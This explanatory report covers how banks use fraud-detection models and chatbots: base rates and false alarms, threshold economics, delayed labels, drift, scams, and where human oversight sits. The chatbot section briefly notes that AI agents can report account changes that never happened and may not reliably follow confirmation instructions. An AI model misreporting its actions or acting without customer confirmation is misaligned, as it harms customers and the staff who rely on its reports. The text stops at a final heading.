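# Over-reliance on automated decision systems in banking: chatbots, fraud detection and human oversight

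## What do banks automate, and when does reliance become over-reliance?

Banks use automated decision systems to answer customers and to flag payments, claims and accounts that look fraudulent. Some of these systems act by themselves, while others make recommendations to an employee, who then acts. Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its accuracy or the bank's ability to correct its mistakes justifies. A bank can let an accurate program approve millions of card payments unattended without over-relying on it, provided that someone can find and undo the mistakes.

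### One payment and one complaint

When a customer uses a debit card to buy a £400 bicycle, the shop's terminal sends a request through the shop's bank and the card network to the bank that issued the card, which has a second or two to answer. The issuing bank's software first runs checks with definite answers, such as whether the card is valid and whether the account holds £400. Another program compares the payment with the customer's past spending and with known frauds, and gives it a score. If the score is below the bank's threshold, the payment goes through. If the score is higher, the system may decline the payment or ask the customer to confirm it in the bank's app. Up to this point, everything happens too quickly for an employee to review the payment.

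This payment scores too high, so the system declines it and raises an alert, which flags the case for action or review. A person may then get involved. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops on AI with 13 of them in 2025. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025*, the banks describe fraud models that run in real time and produce alerts for specialist investigators to follow up. All of the banks kept people involved at some point, though in some cases only afterwards, for instance when a client complained. These are the banks' own accounts, which the ECB did not present as a supervisory assessment.

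A complaint can therefore be the first time any employee looks at the case. When the customer without a bicycle types a complaint into the app, a chatbot replies, either with a stored answer about declined cards or with one it composes. If that fails, the bank hands the customer to an employee, a step known as escalation. Software may well have filled in the employee's screen with the fraud score, a summary of the chat and perhaps a draft answer, but the employee still unblocks the card, offers compensation or rejects the complaint.

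Banks arrange these steps differently, and can design the handover to a person well or badly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published examples in October 2026. One firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to identify customers who might need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes another firm that used AI to refine its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers first.

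### Rules, classifiers, chatbots and agents

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote, such as "decline any payment from a cancelled card". Anyone who can read the rule can see why it fired. A trained classifier also assigns each case to a category, such as fraud or not fraud, usually by scoring it, but it learns how to score from past cases. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, writes its own answers, while older chatbots chose from stored ones. This lets it handle questions that nobody foresaw, but its answers can be false. An AI agent not only answers questions but also takes actions, such as moving money or changing a record.

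Banks use classifiers for much of their fraud detection. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that the 13 workshop banks mostly used neural networks and models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests. None of the banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, and none used generative AI, the family that includes LLMs, to detect fraud. The sample is small, and the findings may be dated because the field moves quickly. Banks do use generative AI for other purposes. Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that they use it in IT operations, legal and document work, and front-line tasks such as customer support.

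### Retail and commercial customers

Retail banking serves individuals. It handles a very large number of mostly small cases, such as card purchases, transfers, state benefit payments and questions typed into a service chat. A wrong decision usually affects only one household, but it can do serious harm. A family that lives on a benefit payment may miss the rent if the bank blocks its account for a week. Most retail customers also have no named person at the bank they can ring.

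Commercial banking serves businesses, so an error tends to affect other people too. A business may send its payroll to the bank as one file of hundreds of salaries due by a deadline, so a hold on that file delays everyone's wages. In a common supplier payment fraud, a business receives an invoice that appears to come from a known supplier but gives new account details. The business approves the payment in good faith, and little about it looks odd except the payee. Banks also check who owns and controls a company, as part of know-your-customer checks, and compare names with sanctions lists. A false match can delay a payment or make a firm lose its account.

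American supervisors treat that last group of uses as sensitive. In June 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported, citing people familiar with the examinations, that two federal regulators had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, know-your-customer checks and sanctions screening. The examiners also asked who had authority to intervene and whether banks had a "kill switch" to shut a system down.

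### Who can stop the system

A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect, like an investigator who has to release each held transfer. Nobody was in the loop for the customer buying the bicycle. A human on the loop monitors automated actions and can stop or reverse them, like a member of a team that watches the number of declined payments on a dashboard and can switch off a faulty rule.

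Automation researchers use finer scales. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the reviewer is too busy to respond, a level-five system takes no action, and a legitimate payment may sit in a queue, while a level-six system carries out all its suggestions, including the mistaken ones.

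Banks use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. The ECB noted that the banks at its workshop interpreted it differently, and that at some of them the human only explained credit decisions to customers who asked. A person in that role helps customers but doesn't approve the decisions. When a bank says it keeps a human in the loop, it is hard to assess that assurance without knowing what the person can stop, and when.

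### How far automation has gone

In January, Jones's *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (2026) reported evidence to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that more than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. The Bank of England and the FCA published a newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the mix of respondents and the questions both changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes. The respondents include insurers and investment firms as well as banks.

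The more detailed answers come from 105 firms that completed the full survey. Four in five had deployed AI agents, and DIGIT lists the levels of autonomy they gave those agents. A firm could report more than one level.

| What the agent may do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
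| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Agents seem likely to spread soonest in customer contact. About 16% of these firms used them for automated customer communications, and 34% either used them or planned to. Only 9% or fewer used or planned to use them to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes.

The 2% in the table covers only agents, so it does not show that people still approve nearly everything. An ordinary fraud classifier also declines card payments without anyone's approval, but few people would call it an agent. The previous survey, in 2024, asked about AI uses in general. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making, although only 2% were fully autonomous.

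For the euro area, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), dated November, states that more than 90% of the banks under its supervision use AI and 85% use generative AI. It lists fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer services among the uses, but gives no percentage for each. The 2025 workshops allow a rough estimate for fraud detection. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for it, and the ECB put those ten at about 26% of the large banks reporting such a use. That would make about 38 banks, or around a third of the 110 that reported for 2024. The share of banks with any automated fraud detection must be far higher, since fixed rules do not count as AI, and Singh and colleagues note that it was unclear whether logistic regression, an old and common statistical method for scoring, counts either.

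Elsewhere, adoption figures depend heavily on what the surveyors counted. *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (Central Banking, 2026) reports a Bank of Japan survey in which most institutions found the technology usable but in need of improvement. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) gives a figure of 90% for generative AI in Hong Kong, but that includes firms that only plan to adopt it; 13% had agents in place. In India, by contrast, the central bank found that 21% of surveyed institutions were implementing or developing AI, mostly for basic purposes such as simple chatbots (Wadhwa, *21% of surveyed banks, institutions implementing/developing AI*).

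### Two levels of over-reliance, and the opposite error

A bank can use automated systems widely without over-relying on them. Over-reliance depends on what people do with the output and what the bank could do if the output were wrong.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what the system did not flag. An investigator shows the first tendency when he or she opens an alert, sees a very high score and blocks the account without reading the customer's explanation. The second matters in a bank because an investigator who works only from the queue of alerts will not see a fraudulent payment that scored low, however carefully he or she reads each case.

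A bank as a whole can also be over-reliant, when it no longer has the staff, skills or procedures to correct the system. In a hypothetical case, a supplier updates its fraud model, and the model begins to decline legitimate payments from one region. Complaints increase, but nobody at the bank can explain the declines, the supplier is slow to reply, and the bank retired its old rules two years ago. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not help, because no reviewer has deferred to the model.

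The UK survey shows some signs of this second condition. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. Third-party systems made up 53% of the systems firms rated as highly material. For these, according to Legal 500, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Only a minority had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider, and only around half reported ongoing monitoring once a system was live. In the euro area, few of the ECB's workshop banks had explicit fallback procedures in case the AI failed.

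These figures suggest that many firms would have to wait for someone else to find a fault in a bought-in model. They do not prove over-reliance, because such a model may be more accurate than anything the bank could build, and a good contract may get faults repaired quickly.

Relying too little on automation is also an error. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or under-use "disuse". They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, which is a problem for banks because most fraud alerts turn out to be false. An investigator who has closed fifty false alerts in a morning may close the next one without reading it, even though it may be a real theft. The paper's fourth term, "abuse", refers to designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on the people who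 work with the automation. This is close to how a bank gets into the second kind of over-reliance.

Disuse can affect a whole bank too. The American Bankers Association, a trade body, surveyed its industry in early 2026, and most banks thought that doing nothing with AI was the greater risk. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), they feared that a bank that stayed out would lose its internal expertise and become more dependent on vendors. A trade body has reasons to favour adoption, but the argument is fair, because a bank that has never run its own model is poorly placed to notice when a supplier's model goes wrong.

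## How does a fraud-detection system decide, and why are most of its alerts false alarms?

Most fraud alerts are false because fraud is rare. A bank handles so many legitimate payments that even a very small error rate produces more false alerts than there are frauds. The bank can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer payments, but then it misses more fraud, so it has to decide how many legitimate payments it will stop for each fraudulent one it catches. It has to make this decision with poor information about how well its system works.

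### From a payment to a score

The system begins with the payment request, which for the £400 bicycle includes the amount, the time, the shop and the card. The bank adds what it has stored about the customer, such as earlier payments and, for online purchases, the devices and internet addresses the customer has used.

Software then turns this data into features, the measurements a model works with. Typical features are how £400 compares with the customer's usual spending, how far the shop is from the last one, whether the customer has paid this payee before, and how many payments have been made with the card in the past hour. Few of these mean much on their own. Plenty of people buy bicycles or get new phones, but a £400 payment to a new payee, from a phone the bank first saw ten minutes ago, deserves a closer look.

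Banks rarely publish the features their fraud-detection systems use. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) released a public substitute, the Bank Account Fraud dataset. It covers a related problem, fraudulent applications to open an account online, and contains a million synthetic applications modelled on those a real bank received. Each has 30 features, such as whether the phone number is valid and how often people apply from the same postcode.

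Fixed rules can act on single features or simple combinations of them, such as declining any card that has made ten payments in a minute. Trained models weigh many features at once. To train boosted decision trees, a program builds one small tree, then another to correct the first one's errors, and repeats this for many rounds. The model adds up the trees' outputs to get the score. A neural network can process a customer's payments in order and detect patterns such as a run of tiny test purchases before a large one. A graph network uses the links between accounts, devices and merchants, so it can raise the score of a new account with little activity if it shares a phone with three known fraudulent accounts.

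Boosted trees have long been the default choice, and *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes them as the dominant approach in deployed anti-money-laundering systems. According to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026), tree models matched purpose-built graph detectors across the ten datasets of one benchmark once the trees had simple summaries of each account's neighbours.

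Large neural networks may be changing this. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the app-based bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records. Compared with the bank's earlier fraud model, the largest version raised precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, by 16.7%, and recall, the share of fraudulent cases that the system flags, by 64.7%. These gains are relative, and Revolut treats the absolute figures as commercially sensitive, so recall could have risen from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 82%. The model also processes each customer's history separately, so it cannot detect that twenty customers are all paying the same suspicious account. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) also reports a relative gain of 111% in detecting abnormal behaviour, compared with models already in use.

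*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at the payments company Ant International in much more detail. Its neural network reads up to 300 of a user's past transactions. Fetching that history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and scoring takes another 47 on average. The limit for the whole decision is 250 milliseconds.

### From a score to an action

The bank sets a threshold that determines which scores trigger a response. Many banks set several, and respond more mildly to a moderate score than to a very high one.

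| Action | What the bank does | What a mistake costs an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Lets the payment through | Nothing |
| Challenge | Asks the customer to confirm in the app or with a code | A few seconds, or an abandoned purchase |
| Hold | Delays this payment while it checks | A late payment, perhaps a missed deadline |
| Block | Refuses this payment | A failed purchase and a call to the bank |
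| Freeze | Stops all use of the account | No access to wages or rent money until the bank lifts the freeze |

A bank can choose a threshold by deciding how many customers it is prepared to bother. Ant International intervenes in the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. A bank can also limit the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that the system flags. Jesus and colleagues use a 5% limit for account applications. They say clients in the industry typically impose this limit because each wrongly flagged applicant may take their business elsewhere.

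### Rare fraud and false alarms

Suppose a bank scores 1,000,000 payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent, is then 0.05%. The system has a recall of 80%, so it flags 400 of the 500 frauds. Its false-positive rate is only 0.5%, but there are 999,500 legitimate payments, so it also flags about 4,998 of those. Of the 5,398 alerts, 400 are real, a precision of about 7.4%.

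If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the whole batch takes about 900 hours, or a week's work for 24 investigators. They spend about 833 of those hours checking honest customers.

The system in this example classifies 99.5% of payments correctly. A system that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% correctly, because it would miss only the 500 frauds. This is why fraud specialists pay little attention to overall accuracy.

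For any base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When fraud is rare, there are roughly *f*/(*br*) false alerts for every real one, or 12.5 in the example. To make half of the alerts real without lowering recall, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.04%, or one legitimate payment in 2,500.

Real base rates can be lower still. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), a joint work of the European Banking Authority and the ECB, gives fraud rates for the European Economic Area in 2024. Applying the example's recall and false-positive rate to them gives these results:

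| Type of payment | Fraudulent share, by number | Resulting precision |
|---|---|---|
| Remote card payments, such as online purchases | 0.068% | 9.8% |
| All card payments | 0.015% | 2.3% |
| Credit transfers | 0.002% | 0.3% |

These rates probably understate how common fraud is among the payments a detection system checks, because they count only frauds that succeeded, not attempts that the bank stopped. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body UK Finance, estimates that British firms prevented 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. That suggests attempts could be around three times as common as successful frauds. But tripling the rate for all card payments would still leave precision below 7%.

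Research papers report much higher figures, often because their test data contain a far larger share of fraud than real payments do. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), which tests a system built on an LLM, 5.04% of the 16,140 test payments were fraudulent. The researchers kept every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments, and they warn against reading the results as the system's precision in production. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), about 3.4% of the test payments were fraudulent, and a model with a strict threshold reached 85.7% precision, with 28.1% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.167%. If only 0.05% of payments were fraudulent, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 8%.

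Han and colleagues adjusted their tests to reflect real traffic. They report average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each point where lowering the threshold catches one more fraud. In their main comparison, the best model's average precision was below 1% in each of three businesses. This measure is strict because it includes the frauds that are hardest to find. Precision is higher among the cases the model scores highest.

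A better model would still help a great deal. In *SecureBank* (2025), a model caught 76 of 99 frauds in a card test set with 31 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.0545%. At the example's base rate, about 41% of that model's alerts would be real fraud. For comparison, *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) assumes that about 10% are real at a hypothetical regional bank. But 99 frauds is a small sample, and nobody has shown that the *SecureBank* model would do as well in a working bank.

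### A stricter threshold

If the bank in the example raises its threshold, it flags fewer fraudulent payments and fewer legitimate ones. Suppose recall falls to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 400 | 300 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 200 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 4,998 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 23% |
| Review time at ten minutes each | 900 hours | 217 hours |

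The stricter threshold spares about 4,000 honest customers a false alarm and saves the bank more than 680 hours of work, but it misses another 100 frauds. Precision has tripled, but that alone doesn't make the stricter threshold better, because a bank could get a precision near 100% by flagging only the few most blatant frauds and missing the rest. The bank needs to know how much each kind of mistake costs to choose between the thresholds.

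### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose the bank can only allow or block the payment, not ask a person to review it. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate payment, and *L* the loss from letting a fraudulent one through.

If the bank blocks the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it allows the payment, the expected cost is *pL*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

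*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a wrongful block costs £20 (*C*) and a missed fraud costs £400 (*L*), the threshold is 20/420, or about 4.8%, so the bank should block even a payment that is 95% likely to be honest. Twenty such payments contain on average one fraud, which would cost £400, while blocking the other nineteen costs £380. When a missed fraud costs much more than a wrongful block, a bank that follows this rule will knowingly block many honest customers, so a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a system is bad.

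If the bank blocks every payment it flags, the rule also favours the stricter of the two thresholds above. With the original threshold, wrongful blocks cost about £100,000 and missed frauds £40,000, a total of £140,000. With the stricter one, the figures are £20,000 and £80,000, a total of £100,000. The original alerts had a precision of 7.4%, above the rule's minimum of 4.8%, but that is an average over all the alerts. The original threshold flags about 4,100 payments that the stricter one does not, and only 100 of these (2.4%) are frauds, so these extra payments are not worth blocking.

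A bank shouldn't use one value of *L* for every payment. The threshold rises to 33% when £40 is at stake and falls to 0.5% when £4,000 is. For this reason, the tests in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measure the share of fraudulent dollars that a model catches. *C* also varies, because wrongly freezing an account can do far more harm than wrongly blocking a payment. A bank therefore needs stronger evidence for a freeze, unless the freeze would also prevent a larger fraud.

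The threshold also depends on whether the bank counts its customers' losses as well as its own. The EBA and ECB found that payment users bore around 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. A bank that counted only its own 15% of a £400 loss would use *L* = £60, and its threshold would rise from 4.8% to 25%. UK banks must reimburse many scam victims, which gives them more reason to stop a doubtful transfer. In the first year of the reimbursement rules, customers got back 88% of the losses covered. Under either arrangement, a bank may leave the time a customer loses to a false alarm out of *C*.

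Finally, the rule needs a real probability, and many scores are not probabilities. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026) points out that a model can rank payments well even when its scores poorly match the observed frequency of fraud. In an extreme example, the SecureBank test assumed a 50:1 cost ratio, for which the formula gives a threshold of about 2%, but the cutoff that worked on the test model's scores was 99.91%. A bank that took those scores literally and blocked every payment above 2% could have stopped many honest customers. Before using the rule, a bank has to calibrate the scores, adjusting them so that about 5% of the payments scored at 5% turn out to be fraudulent.

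The numbers in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) are closer to the rule. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model on the Bank Account Fraud data and set its threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%. At that threshold, 0.051, the model caught 57.9% of fraudulent applications. If the scores were true probabilities, the threshold would imply that a missed fraudster costs about 19 times as much as a wrongly rejected applicant. The dataset's monthly fraud rate runs from 0.85% to 1.5%, so between 9% and 15% of flagged applications would be fraudulent.

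### Late and missing labels

All these calculations assume that the bank knows its recall and false-positive rate. To measure them, it needs a label for each payment showing whether the payment was fraudulent. These labels arrive slowly, because a customer may not notice a strange payment until the monthly statement comes, and then has to dispute it.

Han and colleagues measured how long fraud labels took to arrive for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the labels that had arrived by late October, 65.5% came within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60 days and 98.3% within 120. A bank that judged its model after a month would have seen only about two thirds of these frauds, and would have counted some of its correct alerts as false alarms. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes such a case, in which the number of flagged users kept growing after the last confirmed fraud.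 The researchers attributed the gap to incomplete labels and concluded that the measured precision understated the true precision.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait between a decision and its label the "blind period". Operational delays add to this wait, so a bank may need six months or longer to confirm a problem it has begun to suspect, while the faulty model keeps making decisions.

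When a bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent, because the customer has no charge to dispute. The customer who wanted a bicycle complained, so the bank learned that the payment was genuine. Another customer might have paid with a different bank's card instead, and the first bank's records would look the same as if it had stopped a thief. A bank that treats every blocked payment as fraud unless the customer complains will overrate its system. It will also train its next model on data that lack confirmed outcomes for the payments that the old model scored as most suspicious. The Bank Account Fraud data have a mild form of this gap, because the original bank never learned whether the applicants it had screened out beforehand were fraudsters.

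Ant International dealt with the problem by letting payments to small and medium-sized merchants go through for eight weeks in the summer of 2026 while three models scored them without intervening. Once the researchers could see which payments were fraudulent, they checked how many of these each model had placed in its top 0.5% of scores. The new neural network had ranked 29.8% of the risky transactions that high, an older neural network 16.5%, and the boosted-tree model 7.4%.

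In the next stage, each model made real decisions on its own random share of the traffic. The new model's rate of chargebacks (card payments reversed after a dispute) was 28% lower by value than the boosted trees', with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 42%. A reduction of about this size is consistent with the fourfold gain in recall, because raising the share of frauds caught from 7.4% to 29.8% lowers the share missed from 92.6% to 70.2%, a 24% reduction. Some later chargebacks will be missing from the result, since the last payments had only 11 days of follow-up.

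Letting suspected fraud through is expensive, so few banks would want to do it across all their transactions. A cheaper method is to let through or thoroughly investigate a small random sample.

### Fraudsters who adapt

The fraud may have changed by the time the labels arrive. Drift is any change in fraud or in ordinary behaviour that makes a model trained on older data less accurate. Some drift has innocent causes, such as a new payment app becoming popular, but fraudsters also cause it deliberately by trying different methods until one works.

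Han and colleagues traced one such history. After the system rejected a payment, the fraudster tried a new card on the same device. After a second rejection, the fraudster switched both card and device but used the same internet address. This third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. Other fraudsters "warm" an account with months of routine-looking payments before they misuse it.

Jesus and colleagues built a version of their dataset to test the effect of drift. The first six months contain extra features that help to identify fraud, but in the last two months those features stop helping. Models trained on the first part did much worse on the second. The models that performed best on the original data were not always the best once conditions changed, so a bank that chooses a model based on last year's results may choose the wrong one.

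AI gives fraudsters new ways to pass checks that used to work. Jagtiani and colleagues report that in 2021 criminals in the United Arab Emirates imitated an executive's voice and persuaded a bank manager, who had spoken to the real executive before, to approve a $35 million transfer. In the UK Finance report, the security firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals who use deepfakes and invented identities to pass the document and selfie checks for opening an account. Both firms sell fraud detection, so they benefit if the threat looks large.

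Buying more models doesn't necessarily help. Jagtiani and colleagues warn that if the payment model, the voice check and the anomaly detector were all trained on the same past data, they may all miss the same new fraud. They suggest that banks treat disagreement between models as a warning and slow the payment down. This only works if the models are different enough to disagree.

### Unequal error rates

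An overall false-positive rate can also hide large differences between customers. Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on the Bank Account Fraud data, and the best-performing ones were more than three times as likely to flag honest applicants over 50 as honest younger ones. With an overall false-positive rate of 5% and the dataset's mix of ages, a threefold gap would mean that a bank wrongly flagged about 3% of honest younger applicants and 10% of honest older ones.

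In these data, 1.8% of the older group's applications are fraudulent, compared with 0.9% of the younger group's. The researchers suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer them larger credit lines. An honest 60-year-old applicant therefore resembles a typical fraudster more than an honest 30-year-old does. When the researchers generated data with equal fraud rates, many models treated the two groups more equally. But the researchers were surprised to find that much larger differences in fraud rates did not make the models more unequal. Fraud rates seem to explain at most part of the gap.

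The data are synthetic and based on one bank's applications, so another bank's ratio could be quite different. A bank that finds such a gap can narrow it by raising the threshold for older applicants, but would then let through more criminals who impersonate them.

### Scams in which the customer authorises the payment

In the frauds described so far, a criminal pretends to be the customer. In an authorised-payment scam, a criminal tricks the real customer into sending the money. UK Finance counted 248,070 such cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19% on the year before. There were 3.8 million cases of unauthorised fraud, with losses of £703.4 million, so the average loss was about £2,300 for an authorised scam and about £180 for an unauthorised fraud.

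These scams defeat many of the features described above. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that the login details, device and timing all look legitimate because they are genuine. A challenge is little use either, since the customer wants the payment to go through and will confirm it. The EBA warned in December 2025 that fraudsters were manipulating legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent transactions, which gets them past the strong authentication that EU law requires. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 71% of fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from 55% in 2023, but it remains uncommon in card fraud.

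These scams are easier to stop when the customer means to pay a genuine supplier, solicitor or bank but sends the money to a criminal's account. The bank can compare the intended payee's name with the name on the account, and a well-timed warning may make the customer reconsider. British losses from invoice scams and from impersonation of banks and the police fell in 2025 to their lowest since 2020.

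In the other group, the customer pays the intended person, but the investment, the goods or the romance is fake. The payee's name matches, and a customer who trusts the payee is likely to ignore a warning. These scams often start with small payments that look normal. By the time the victim sends £20,000, the payee is familiar, so the payment gets a lower fraud score than it would if the payee were new. Losses from this group rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Victims can take years to realise they have been defrauded, so the fraud labels arrive later than for almost any other fraud.

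Only about 0.002% of credit transfers are fraudulent, but the average fraudulent transfer in the European figures was €2,155. If a wrongful block costs €20, the two-action rule has the bank block any transfer with more than about a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent, including some that are 99% likely to be genuine.

Business customers face the same problem on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) recounts how an employee in Hong Kong lost more than $25 million after a video meeting with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. The bank received the instruction from someone entitled to give it. Jagtiani and colleagues put the loss at $3.2 million, apparently because they thought the $25 million was in Hong Kong dollars.

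Jagtiani and colleagues conclude that banks should use AI to slow risky payments, since a delay gives people time to discover the deception. As evidence, they cite a 2% fall in British authorised-payment losses in 2024, after banks invested in ways to interrupt payments. UK Finance has since revised its figures, which now show that losses rose in 2024, from £459.7 million to £484.0 million, and then rose more steeply in 2025. The national totals therefore no longer support the claim, though delays may still help, since losses could have grown faster without them.

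Banks can also look at the account that receives the money. Stolen funds often pass through mules, people who let criminals use their accounts, sometimes without knowing it. Linked accounts leave traces that don't appear in one customer's payment history. But confirmation is slow here too. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* reports a test with ten institutions in which 78% of the payments in fraud rings took place before any institution had confirmed the ring. Of the 39 payments that came after another bank's confirmation, a bank acting alone caught 19, and one that shared information caught 28.

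Other evidence never reaches the payment data. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a system trained to recognise scams from customer-service conversations while they are still going on. In one example, a customer explains that callers insisted on gift cards, claiming that no other payment would be quick enough to keep the electricity on. In the payment data, this would have looked like an ordinary $500 purchase.

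## How do bank chatbots work, and where do they fail?

How a bank chatbot fails depends on its design. A bot with stored answers fails mainly by misunderstanding the customer. One that writes its own answers can also give false information. An AI agent can make the wrong change to an account or report a change that never happened. In tests, the best agents complete many banking tasks but often fail a task they passed on an earlier try.

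The message "I don't recognise this payment" is a good test of any chatbot design because it can mean several things, and the bank has to handle each one differently. A thief may have used the customer's card, or the customer may have forgotten a subscription or sent the money to a scammer.

### Menus and intent matching

The simplest bots offer buttons such as "Cards" and "Payments", or look for keywords, and then follow a decision tree to a stored answer. Much of the US financial industry still used bots like these in 2023, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's study *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023).

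A more flexible bot uses an intent classifier, which sorts messages much as a fraud model sorts payments. An intent is what the customer wants, such as to report a lost card. The bank attaches a stored answer or a fixed series of questions to each intent. Banking77, a public collection of messages that researchers use for testing, has 77 intents.

For the unrecognised payment, the bot might pick "card payment not recognised", reply that shops often trade under another name, and link to the dispute form. That helps if it was a card payment, but the customer didn't mention a card. Lists of bank intents also include unrecognised direct debits, unrecognised cash withdrawals, pending card payments, compromised cards and double charges.

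When a customer's message could match several intents, the bot can ask which one the customer means. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) describes a method that keeps every plausible intent and, if the list is short, asks the customer to choose. The list can also be long, as with one message about an unrecognised direct debit that left 38 intents.

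Some banks now use intent matching only as a first step. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes Ryt Bank in Malaysia, whose classifier sorts messages into a few broad types, such as payments and general questions, and passes each to a specialised agent. The developers trained it on about 100,000 examples of the informal language that customers use. It sends "pay people I owe" to the payment agent, which asks for the missing details. A bot that only matched keywords might also send "I don't recognise this payment" to the payment agent, even though the customer isn't trying to make a payment.

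### Answers written from bank documents

An LLM's training doesn't reliably cover one bank's current fees or dispute rules, so banks add retrieval. For each message, software searches the bank's documents and gives the most relevant ones to the LLM, which writes a reply based on them. The search may compare words, and it may also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. With embeddings, "I don't recognise this payment" can match an article called "Disputing a transaction".

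The reply can be much more specific than a stored answer. If the customer adds that the payment went to a gym where their membership ended in March, the bot can explain how to dispute a charge from a cancelled subscription. But a bot that can only read documents can't look up the payment, and the customer still has to file the dispute.

### Agents that act on the account

An agent has tools, which are functions in the bank's systems. At each turn, the LLM produces either a message to the customer or a request to run a tool, such as one that looks up a transaction or freezes a card. Other software runs the tool and returns the result, which the LLM uses for its next turn.

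For the unrecognised payment, an agent would identify the customer, look up recent transactions and ask which one the customer means. It would then ask whether the customer still has the card, offer to freeze it and file a dispute, and do both once the customer agrees.

A bank can try to control these actions through written instructions. The sample bank policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to list the details of any change and get a clear "yes" before making it. An LLM may not follow such an instruction every time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, use a firmer control in which the agent can only prepare a draft, and ordinary software submits it if the details match what the customer confirmed.

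*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built by the British bank NatWest. The agent asks customers questions, classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, and routes the customer to a specialist team, but it doesn't decide the claim. The researchers tested it on about 3,000 simulated conversations based on old phone calls. With the best LLM, its classifications were 30.6% more accurate than those of the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the gain was 16%. Both gains are relative, so they don't show how often the agent was right.

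### Wrong intents and missing documents

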